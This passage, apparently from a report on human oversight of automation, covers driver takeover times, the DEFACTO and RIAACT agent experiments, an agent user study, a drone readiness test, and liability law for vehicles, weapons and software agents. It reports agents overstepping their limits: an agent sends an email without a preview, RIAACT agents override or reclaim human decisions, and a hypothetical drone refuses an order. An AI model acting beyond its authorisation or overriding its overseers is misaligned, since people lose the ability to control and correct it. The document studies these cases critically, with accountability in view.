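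A planner can measure all of this before the flight. Researchers have made similar measurements of drivers, people directing simulated fire engines, and users of software agents, and their results suggest what a test should include.

### How long drivers need to take over

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a video but must take over when the system reaches its limits and issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer handle the situation. The takeover time is how long the driver needs to take over.

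Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of the range comes from what the drivers had to do. In one study they braked for a bright red stop sign, which took 0.87 seconds on average. In another they got a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. A slow takeover therefore doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded faster, and Zhang and colleagues recommend more research on the difference between ability and motivation.

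They analysed the data in three ways, and all three gave the same list of things that go with slower takeovers:

- holding a phone or other device
- doing something else that needs the eyes
- a situation that is not urgent
- facing the first takeover of the experiment
- a warning that is only visual, or no warning at all

Age had no consistent effect, but traffic can matter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists one experiment in which young drivers needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

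Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time. In an earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues, drivers given three seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and those given seven took 3.04. The studies differed in other ways, so the time available may not explain the whole difference. Still, the drone's planner shouldn't be built on the assumption that an operator who takes five minutes under a ten-minute limit would take just as long under a six-minute one.

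An average says little about whether a budget is safe. Takeover times have a long slow tail, and the conditions that raise the average also tend to widen the spread. In their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from the outliers. In another experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a slow tail, about 8% would have needed more than seven seconds. A seven-second budget looks generous beside the average, but it would fail one such driver in twelve. (These drivers were not under time pressure, so some could probably have been quicker.)

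Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits every driver, and propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. The buffer shouldn't be too long, because a driver who gets a request well before anything looks wrong may treat it as a false alarm. They describe this relationship only qualitatively, so a designer still has to find the right buffer by experiment.

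Simulator results may also differ from behaviour on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Similarly, a rescue service that times its operators in a classroom may not learn how quickly they would take over during a flood.

### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

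Before a driver can act, they must notice the request, understand the situation, choose a response and move their hands and feet into place. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect only the last step. Studies cited by Liang and colleagues found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore end their timing at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

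Even this standard is modest, because a driver can turn the wheel two degrees in the wrong direction. Martens and Zhang point out that their meta-analysis measured takeover time, not quality. The equivalent mistake for the drone would be to count the operator opening the picture within a minute as supervision.

Feng and colleagues compare an inattentive user of a "watch mode" to a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel but lets their mind wander. If the screen shows too little detail about the agent's plans and actions, errors are hard to spot, but too much detail overwhelms the user. The reasoning an agent displays also may not match how it reached its decision.

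The person must also understand the system, as well as pay attention to it. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months. The drivers had formed their own theories of what the car could detect. One had watched it swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another believed it would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones. A third said it tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not detect the road beyond. The drivers used these theories to decide when to trust the car but had few ways to check them.

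Twelve of the 16 drove Teslas and the researchers recruited partly through social media, so the interviews can't show how common any belief is, but they do show that a driver can still be guessing after six months of experience. If a guess is wrong and someone gets hurt, the driver may have had control of the car but not the knowledge that would make it fair to blame them, and the manufacturer would have to explain why it gave drivers so little information. The drone's operator needs to know, for example, that the software was trained mostly on examples of people on rooftops and may miss a swimmer.

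### When human input made a team do worse

Drivers are usually asked to take over from a system that has reached its limits, but an operator may also interfere with one that was doing well. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments with DEFACTO, a prototype in which a human incident commander worked with a team of simulated fire engines, each controlled by a software agent. Several buildings were on fire at the start, and the team tried to save as many others as possible.

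The researchers compared four ways of deciding which engine went to which fire:

- The agents decided everything among themselves.
- The human decided everything.
- Each agent tried to decide and passed on to the human whatever it could not do immediately.
- The whole team of agents tried first and passed on whatever was left.

Three volunteers each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, three for each combination of team size (4, 6 or 10 engines) and one of three arrangements involving the human. The score was the number of buildings saved. With four engines, the agents alone saved about 50, and the arrangements involving the human saved more. With ten engines, the agents alone beat every arrangement involving the human for two of the three volunteers.

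Two volunteers and their agents saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four under the arrangements in which agents passed tasks to the human, while agents working alone saved more. Performance recovered with ten engines. Further analysis suggests that these volunteers still gave plenty of orders but sent fewer engines to each fire, and it takes several engines to put a fire out quickly.

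Schurr and colleagues had predicted part of this. Their model assumes that a human makes better decisions than an agent but makes them later, and can direct only a limited number of engines. Suppose, ignoring the delay, that an engine saves ten buildings under human direction and six under an agent's, and that one person can direct five engines. With eight engines, the human saves 50 buildings and the agents alone save 48. With nine, the agents save 54 and the human still saves 50, because four engines go undirected, even though the human's decisions are as good as before. The model also assumes that the quality of those decisions stays constant as the team grows, but the results with six engines give some reason to doubt this.

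Three volunteers are far too few to estimate how often human input does harm, and each result is an average of only three runs. The runs began with the same fires, so the volunteers could learn the layout. But the experiment refutes the assumption, which the researchers say earlier work had encouraged, that adding a human can only help.

Some of the commanders' difficulty may have come from the display. They had only a flat map in these runs, although DEFACTO also offered a three-dimensional view. The researchers tested both views on 20 people who knew the university campus shown. Finding a building took 29.3 seconds on average with the map and 17.1 seconds in three dimensions. The same people also used the map to send engines to two fires. When they then saw the scene in three dimensions, 90% changed their orders. Nobody checked whether the new orders were better, but the results of a test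 of an operator's judgement also depend on the display.

Based on these results, Schurr and colleagues suggest letting a commander direct a small team before giving them a large one, and comparing their score with the agents' own. This gives an estimate of how good the commander's decisions are, which the planner can use to judge whether involving them in a larger team is likely to help.

### Planning time for a disagreement

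If human input sometimes helps and sometimes harms, an agent will carry out some bad orders if it always obeys and lose the good ones if it never does. The human and the agent could discuss their disagreement, but that takes time. *RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), proposed a way to plan for this.

RIAACT treats a team decision as a series of states with a deadline:

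| State | What the team can do next |
|---|---|
| The agent holds the decision | Let the agent decide, or transfer the decision to the human |
| The human holds the decision | Let the human decide, or transfer the decision to the agent |
| The agent has decided and the human disagrees | Try to resolve the disagreement, or carry out the agent's decision |
| The human has decided and the agent predicts a much worse result | Try to resolve the disagreement, or carry out the human's decision |
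| Either has decided and the other has no objection | Carry out the decision |
| Finished | Nothing. The decision earns its reward if it came before the deadline |

"No objection" includes cases where the agent knows too little to object, so it is weak evidence that the human is right.

Each action takes an uncertain amount of time. The method used for the office assistant Friday also allowed for delays, but it divided time into steps. Coarse steps can miss the moment when the best action changes, and fine steps make the calculation very slow. RIAACT instead calculates the best action for every possible amount of time remaining.

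In the researchers' first test, a human needed about three seconds to decide and an agent about half a second. Resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the human held the decision, the best plan was to leave it with them if more than 3.6 seconds remained, and otherwise to give it to the agent. If the human disagreed with the agent's decision, trying to resolve the disagreement was worthwhile only with at least 14.8 seconds left.

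The last figure follows from the rewards. An agent's decision was worth 5 buildings if the human disagreed with it and 6 if they agreed. If the team started a discussion and missed the deadline, it got nothing. With a probability *q* of finishing in time, a discussion is therefore worthwhile only if

6*q* > 5, or *q* > 83%

At 14.8 seconds, *q* is about 85% once the time to carry out the decision is included. (For human decisions the paper gives 6 with agreement and 7.5 without, but it also states that agreement earns more, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

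The threshold is so high because the team cannot stop a discussion once it has begun. A 2009 version of RIAACT removed this restriction by adding interruptible actions, which the team can break off at any moment. Suppose the chance of agreeing in time is only 50%. Without interruption, the discussion is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 buildings, less than the 5 from going ahead at once. If the team can break off just before the deadline and carry out the agent's original decision, the discussion is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 buildings. The drone's planner can use the same idea by letting the operator and the drone exchange objections until shortly before the time-out and specifying whose decision stands if they still disagree.

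The researchers also tested the 2008 version in DEFACTO with six fire engines. A simulated human had made a decision that the agents judged harmful, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. Over 50 runs for each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than either always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision, but its advantage shrank as discussions got longer. In the hardest setting, discussions averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of two, so the team had only about a 5% chance of finishing one in time. The improvement was smallest there but still statistically significant.

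These results show that planning for disagreement can work better than a fixed rule when the length of discussions is known. But no real person argued with the agents. The simulation assumed that a disagreement takes a certain time and then leads to a better decision. A frightened operator might give way to the drone because it sounds certain, or refuse to listen to it, and neither would improve the decision.

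### Who answers when the agent stops waiting or declines an order

RIAACT lets an agent take a decision back from a slow human and question a human's order. The RIAACT paper does not say who is accountable when the agent does either, so these answers are also inferred.

If the drone stops waiting, the planner is accountable for the length of the wait, as with any time-out. The operator's readiness also matters. If operators needed fifteen minutes in exercises and the planner allowed only ten, the planner knew that the wait was a formality. The operator can hardly be held accountable for missing a time limit that nobody had met in the exercises.

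A refusal is different, because the human did decide correctly and in time. Suppose the operator orders the drone to drop the raft, but the drone classifies the trace as a calf and keeps the raft, and a person drowns. Whoever gave the drone the power to refuse and whoever vouched for the classifier must answer for the refusal. Observers may still blame the operator, who is nearest to the failure.

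An operator who insists on an order after the drone objects is more accountable for it. This is fair only if the operator could understand the objection and had time to consider it. The operator can judge almost nothing from "Objection: expected value low", but can check a claim like "the shape has four legs". An operator who saw the second message and ordered the drop without looking again should explain why.

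Someone is also accountable when an agent never objects. If the drone has clear evidence that the trace is a calf but drops its only raft there on the operator's order, the operator answers for the order. The planner, who chose the rules, must explain why they kept that evidence from the operator. DEFACTO's results are a reason to test a policy of always obeying.

### Supervising software agents

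A user who supervises a software agent usually has working controls and plenty of information. Time and attention are more often lacking.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5:

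| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning the user regrets that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the work well.

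The students had a chat window and a terminal that displayed the agent's actions, so in principle they were on the loop, but the email still went out. Watching an agent gives a person control only if there is a pause between when they learn what it is about to do and when it acts.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. Students rated the submission task much like the harmless ones, although it had the highest stakes. But the agent only identified the file and did not submit it, so students could still check its answer. They also acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The safest reading is that people want a say before an agent acts outside the conversation but mind much less when it only gives advice.

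The evidence that the regret was unrelated to the email's quality is also weaker than it sounds, because students rated the email lowest for success. Some of their discomfort may have come from not much liking the email. A better test would compare excellent and mediocre emails, each sent by the agent with and without a preview.

Asking for approval would give these students what they wanted, but people often miss the problems that approval requests are meant to catch. The paid testers in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands. Pochampally and colleagues cite another study in which people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes.

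The two findings are easier to reconcile if the agent rarely asks for confirmation. The students wanted it to ask before sending the email but were fairly content for it to search files and compare offers without asking. If the agent asked only before irreversible actions that affect others, users would have fewer prompts to click through, and each would matter more. Users might still approve carelessly, so the developer would have to test whether they notice a wrong recipient or a false statement in the preview.

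Experience may not solve the problem. Research cited by Pochampally and colleagues suggests that people form expectations of a multi-purpose AI system from their early experiences with it and then revise them only cautiously. A user whose first 50 approvals were harmless may be slow to revise that expectation at the 51st. The same could happen to a drone operator who spends a season confirming detections that are obviously people.

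### A readiness test before the mission

Before take-off, the planner can find out whether the operator is a real safeguard by comparing measured response times and error rates with the deadline. For the flood drone, the test could go as follows:

1. Set the deadline and the pass mark before seeing any results. The deadline here is minute 10, when the cost of waiting rises sharply.
2. Stage heat traces whose true nature the testers know, such as a volunteer in a dry suit, a calf and a warm engine. Include some that the software labels wrongly with high confidence.
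3. Use the real relay, screen and controls. Let the staged traces appear without notice during a long shift, including times when several drones ask at once.
4. Start the clock when the drone sends its question and stop it when the drone receives an answer it can act on.
5. Count an answer as usable only if it is both right and in time.
6. Run the drone's software alone on the same traces, and compare.

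A test has to combine timing and accuracy because an operator can do well on one and badly on the other. An operator who always answers within a minute by approving whatever the drone suggests will also approve its mistakes, while one who is always right but takes eleven minutes may answer too late.

Suppose the exercise has 40 traces on a quiet flight and 40 on a busy one, and gives these invented results:

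| | Quiet flight | Busy flight |
|---|---|---|
| Answers received by minute 10 | 34 | 20 |
| Right answers among them | 30 | 14 |
| Right decisions by the drone after a time-out | 4 | 13 |
| Right decisions in total | 34 | 27 |
| Right decisions if the drone had never asked | 26 | 26 |

On the quiet flight, 75% of the operator's answers are usable, and asking the operator produces eight more right decisions than leaving everything to the drone. On the busy flight, only 35% are usable. Asking then produces one more right decision in 40, and each request means waiting up to ten minutes. The rules still give the operator the raft decision, but on busy days the operator contributes almost nothing to the result, which would not be visible in an average over both flights.

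Forty trials give only a rough estimate. If 30 of 40 answers are usable, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 86%. Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. The operator must answer on time 59 times in a row before testers can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the operator misses fewer than one deadline in 20. A small rescue service may never collect that many trials, and should then give the authoriser the range as well as the percentage.

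An operator's response to the first surprise is worth reporting separately. Drivers respond faster once they have been through a takeover in the same experiment, so later trials may make an operator look readier than they will be when a real problem occurs. Operators are probably also more alert than usual when they know they are being tested, which is a reason to hide the staged traces in ordinary shifts, provided the operators have consented to the practice in general.

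The planner should test the veto separately. In repeated runs, the tester lets the drone prepare to drop a dummy raft and sends "stop" a little later each time, until it no longer works. If the command takes one minute to pass through the relay, it stops working at minute 9. From then on the drone is acting alone, although the operator's screen still shows a minute left. The screen should count down to the last moment when "stop" will still work.

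After each session, the tester can ask the operator how many rafts were left, what the software tends to miss and what the drone would have done if the operator hadn't responded. Operators who can't answer these questions may have responded correctly to the drone by luck. They also lack some of the knowledge that would make it fair to hold them responsible for the drop.

If the operator fails, telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help. The planner can add a second operator, limit how many drones may ask at once, improve the picture, or carry a buoy to buy time. If none of this is enough, the planner can withdraw the raft or let the drone decide. If the drone decides, the authoriser should judge the mission as one in which the drone acts alone, based on the 26 decisions in 40 that it gets right without help.

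## Finding out who answers in law when the agent acts alone

An authoriser who lets the flood drone decide alone needs to know who will be liable if it decides badly. Considering who had control and knowledge can suggest who ought to be accountable, but courts and regulators apply statutes, which usually tie liability to an event. For a self-driving car, the event may be the end of a countdown. For a weapon, it is the order to use it, and for a software agent, it is often its sale or deployment. The person a court punishes may also differ from the one who pays the victim.

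### Britain: liability at the end of a countdown

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains an unusually explicit rule. The government may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which leaves room for some crashes. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or individual with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself.

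The person in the driving seat becomes the "user in charge" while the self-driving feature is on. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, explains that this person must be awake, licensed and within the alcohol limit but doesn't have to watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen but not a phone.

Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, a user in charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity can end if the car issues a transition demand, which requires the user to take control within a set time called the transition period. Once that period ends, the user is liable as a driver again, whether or not they have taken control. By contrast, when the flood drone's operator does not respond, the drone makes the decision.

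Suppose the transition period is ten seconds:

| What happens | Is the user liable for a driving offence? |
|---|---|
| At second 5 the car, still driving itself, cuts across a cyclist | No |
| At second 6 the user takes over, too late to avoid a collision that the car has set up | Only if their own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver |
| At second 12, with no response, the car stops safely but illegally blocks a lane | Yes |
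| At second 12, with no response, the car swerves into another vehicle | No, if the car breached the requirement to deal safely with an unanswered demand |

In the blocked-lane case, the human becomes liable while the software still controls the car. That seems fair if the person fell asleep, because they were responsible for staying awake, but harsh if they had a stroke. The sections on immunity contain no exception for illness, so someone who had a stroke would have to rely on a general defence in criminal law.

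The burden of proof depends on what the user argues. A user who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user in charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the case may depend on the car's record of when it issued the demand.

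The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, a car that the user has parked illegally and left, or anyone who deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to do so. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when they switched the feature on. This is a statutory form of derivative responsibility, because guilt depends on what the person could have known when they gave up control. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if somebody dies.

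When the user is immune, nobody else is held guilty as the driver. The car has committed a "traffic infraction", which allows the government to suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and regulators can issue penalties and orders for redress. Parliament has thus addressed the responsibility gap largely by making a regulated company answerable. A bereaved family may see the company penalised but nobody convicted of dangerous driving.

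A vehicle with no user in charge needs a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It is an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in control and no licensed operator overseeing it, but anyone who could not reasonably have known this has a defence.

Operators may also employ remote assistants, who identify objects or suggest a path when a car is stuck. The UK government thinks the automated driving system should "retain final responsibility" for how the vehicle drives. Porter and colleagues would object that a machine cannot bear legal responsibility. The phrase makes sense only if it means that the self-driving entity is legally responsible for the driving, and the later regulations should make that explicit. The government is clearer that an operator that hires another company to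 do the remote work keeps the legal duty to oversee the journey.

Compensation works differently from criminal liability. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer or another driver. The person in the driving seat may also be able to claim. Victims can therefore be paid before anyone has established who was at fault.

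In December 2026, a British driver who lets the car steer does not yet have this immunity. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 12 June 2026, marks the whole authorisation scheme as "prospective". The government cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. It published a draft on 17 June in *Automated vehicles* (2026), which leaves the rules for handing control to the user in charge until later. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, and the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* also sets a 2027 target.

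The part of the Act that covers permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In London the government can issue a permit only if Transport for London consents. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

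### What the car does while liability moves

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the physical side of a handover. It sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering within its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The 2023 text allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

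The system must monitor whether the driver is available, for example by detecting blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

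After a demand, the handover goes as follows:

1. The system keeps driving and switches off any film or game on the car's display.
2. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. This may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, unless the car has a severe failure.
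4. The hazard lights come on, and the car must not move off again without manual input.

A car that stays at 130 km/h for ten seconds after the demand travels about 361 metres. Braking to a standstill at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The software may therefore control the car for 19 seconds after the demand. If the British transition period were also ten seconds, the user would be liable for roughly the last nine.

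The driver can override the system at any time, except that the car may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. A driver could therefore take over in time and still not have full control. The regulation requires manufacturers to justify parts of this design to the approval authority, but it leaves liability for a crash caused by the suppression to national law.

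National lawmakers have not settled how long the wait should be either. The UK government calls ten seconds a de facto international benchmark, but the 2024 Act contains no figure. A new UN regulation on automated driving systems may leave the choice to manufacturers. The draft the UK government described set no minimum, and manufacturers were expected to justify their own figures. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the new rules. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

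If Britain takes the same approach, a manufacturer will propose when criminal liability passes to its own customer. A shorter takeover period would make the customer liable sooner. The Act limits how short the period can be by requiring rules that give the user enough time to prepare and take over. Because takeover times vary so widely, a regulator should check the proposed period against the slowest results in the manufacturer's tests.

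### Germany: still the driver

German law gives the person in the seat no comparable immunity. Under section 1a(4) of the Road Traffic Act (reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe), anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is still its driver, even though they are not steering.

Under the German rule, the driver may look away from the road but must take over "immediately" when the system prompts them. According to a Bundestag paper, "immediately" means without culpable delay, which depends on the individual case. Because the rule sets no fixed moment at which the driver becomes liable, a court would have to decide afterwards whether somebody who was lawfully reading took too long to put the book down. Drivers can judge their liability more easily under the British rule, but the German rule allows a judge to excuse a driver who had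 good reason to be slow.

The transfer matters less for compensation. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable, so the victim need not prove fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The reinsurer Gen Re reports that a 2017 reform kept this system and doubled the caps for accidents caused by the automated function, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage. The upper house had recommended extending strict liability to manufacturers, but the Bundestag declined. In 2026 the Bundestag research service still described road liability in terms of the strictly liable keeper, the driver at fault and the insurer.

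A 2021 German law covers vehicles that have no driver, the feature that a Bundestag document on the bill uses to distinguish autonomous functions from earlier ones. The law requires a human technical supervisor, who can approve certain manoeuvres or switch the vehicle off remotely. The vehicle's keeper remains strictly liable, even without having done anything wrong, so a victim still has someone to claim from.

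### Driver assistance and the Benavides verdict

With driver assistance, the software may steer and brake, but the human must supervise throughout. The UN regulation on these systems (available on EUR-Lex) classes them as level 2, or partial automation, because they can perform only part of the driving. The driver does not hand over legal responsibility to the system, but a Florida jury decided in 2025 that a driver did not bear all the liability.

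On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot assistance system on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

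The jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The plaintiffs argued that, before the crash, Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jurors accepted that McGee was mostly at fault but also found the design defective and the warnings inadequate.

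Tesla later objected that the jury should not have heard about chief executive Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot, but the judge rejected that argument, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Such claims shape what drivers believe the car can do. A company that relies on a human as its safeguard weakens its position if it also tells that person they are hardly needed. Britain is addressing this in advance with restrictions on marketing automated vehicles, which take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

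In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with briefs filed in July.

The Chamber argues that the verdict would wrongly create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) maintains that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of the three states want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That would reduce them from $200 million to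 about $128 million.

The verdict undermines the idea that a firm can leave all the liability with the operator by telling them to stay alert. However, it does not bind future juries, and the appeals court could still remove or reduce the award. The verdict also contrasts with the 2018 Uber case, in which only the safety driver faced criminal liability. A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company by percentage, which a criminal court cannot do.

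### Weapons: what the commander knew

An autonomous weapon has no equivalent of the transition demand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. The decision to activate or deploy the weapon is therefore usually what matters in law, and a court would examine what the person who made it knew.

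Under command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under their control. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has a somewhat narrower knowledge test, which requires that the commander knew of the crimes or had information from which they should have been able to infer them. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but its military law also recognises command responsibility.

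The doctrine of command responsibility was made for human subordinates. A weapon cannot commit a war crime, because it has no intent. If it attacks civilians and no human subordinate committed a crime, the commander is not liable under the doctrine. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander was directly guilty, and their chances would depend heavily on what the commander knew.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon against military trucks and it destroys an ambulance. If the commander knew that it attacked every large vehicle and that ambulances were nearby, existing law can hold the commander criminally responsible. If tests had shown that it mistook one ambulance in 50 for a truck, a conviction would be much harder. The Rome Statute normally requires awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events, and judges at the International Criminal Court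 have held that awareness of a risk is not enough. National courts may apply a lower standard. If nobody could have predicted the error, probably no individual is guilty.

Those who think existing law is sufficient can cite Wood's argument that setting a weapon's limits beforehand gives humans enough control. States must also answer for violations by their armed forces and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Devitt says legal responsibility requires a suitable connection between a human and the system, in which the human directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. Devitt would create that connection before deployment with a written advance control directive.

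The opposing argument is that such a connection can be too weak when the weapon acts faster than anyone can follow or operates for weeks without needing attention. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, and a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force to people. If a commander could not have foreseen what a weapon would do, a duty to supervise it afterwards helps little unless supervision is possible.

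Both sides are partly right. Existing law covers the state that deploys a weapon and the commander who knows it will hit civilians. It is weakest when a commander knowingly accepts a moderate risk of hitting civilians, because that commander may have had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame but not enough to be convicted of a war crime. This gap is narrower than the one Sparrow described, and legislators could close much of it by making reckless deployment a crime.

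The Pentagon's policy doesn't settle who answers in law when a weapon acts alone. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and comply with the law of war. It does not require a human to approve each strike, and "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. An officer who ignores the directive may face consequences within the department, but a victim cannot sue under it. The Pentagon can also revise the directive, so a planner needs the version in force on the day of the mission.

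International rules may eventually be more specific. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until governments adopt a text, the decision does not change who is liable for a strike.

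### Software agents: no defence that the AI did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, ruling that it was responsible for the information on its website whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

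California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault.

AB 316 therefore still lets the people involved dispute which of them is responsible. If a coding agent overwrites a colleague's work, its developer can't plead that the agent acted by itself, but the developer and the user can still blame each other. If the claim is for negligence and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, the victim may still lose.

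Contract law often binds the person who uses a software agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed its actions. A traveller whose agent books a flight for the wrong day may therefore have to pay for it. The case is harder when the software exceeds its instructions. If a human agent did so, a court could ask what authority the principal gave and what authority the other side could reasonably believe the agent had. American agency law generally treats a program as a tool rather than a legal agent, so those rules apply at best by analogy.

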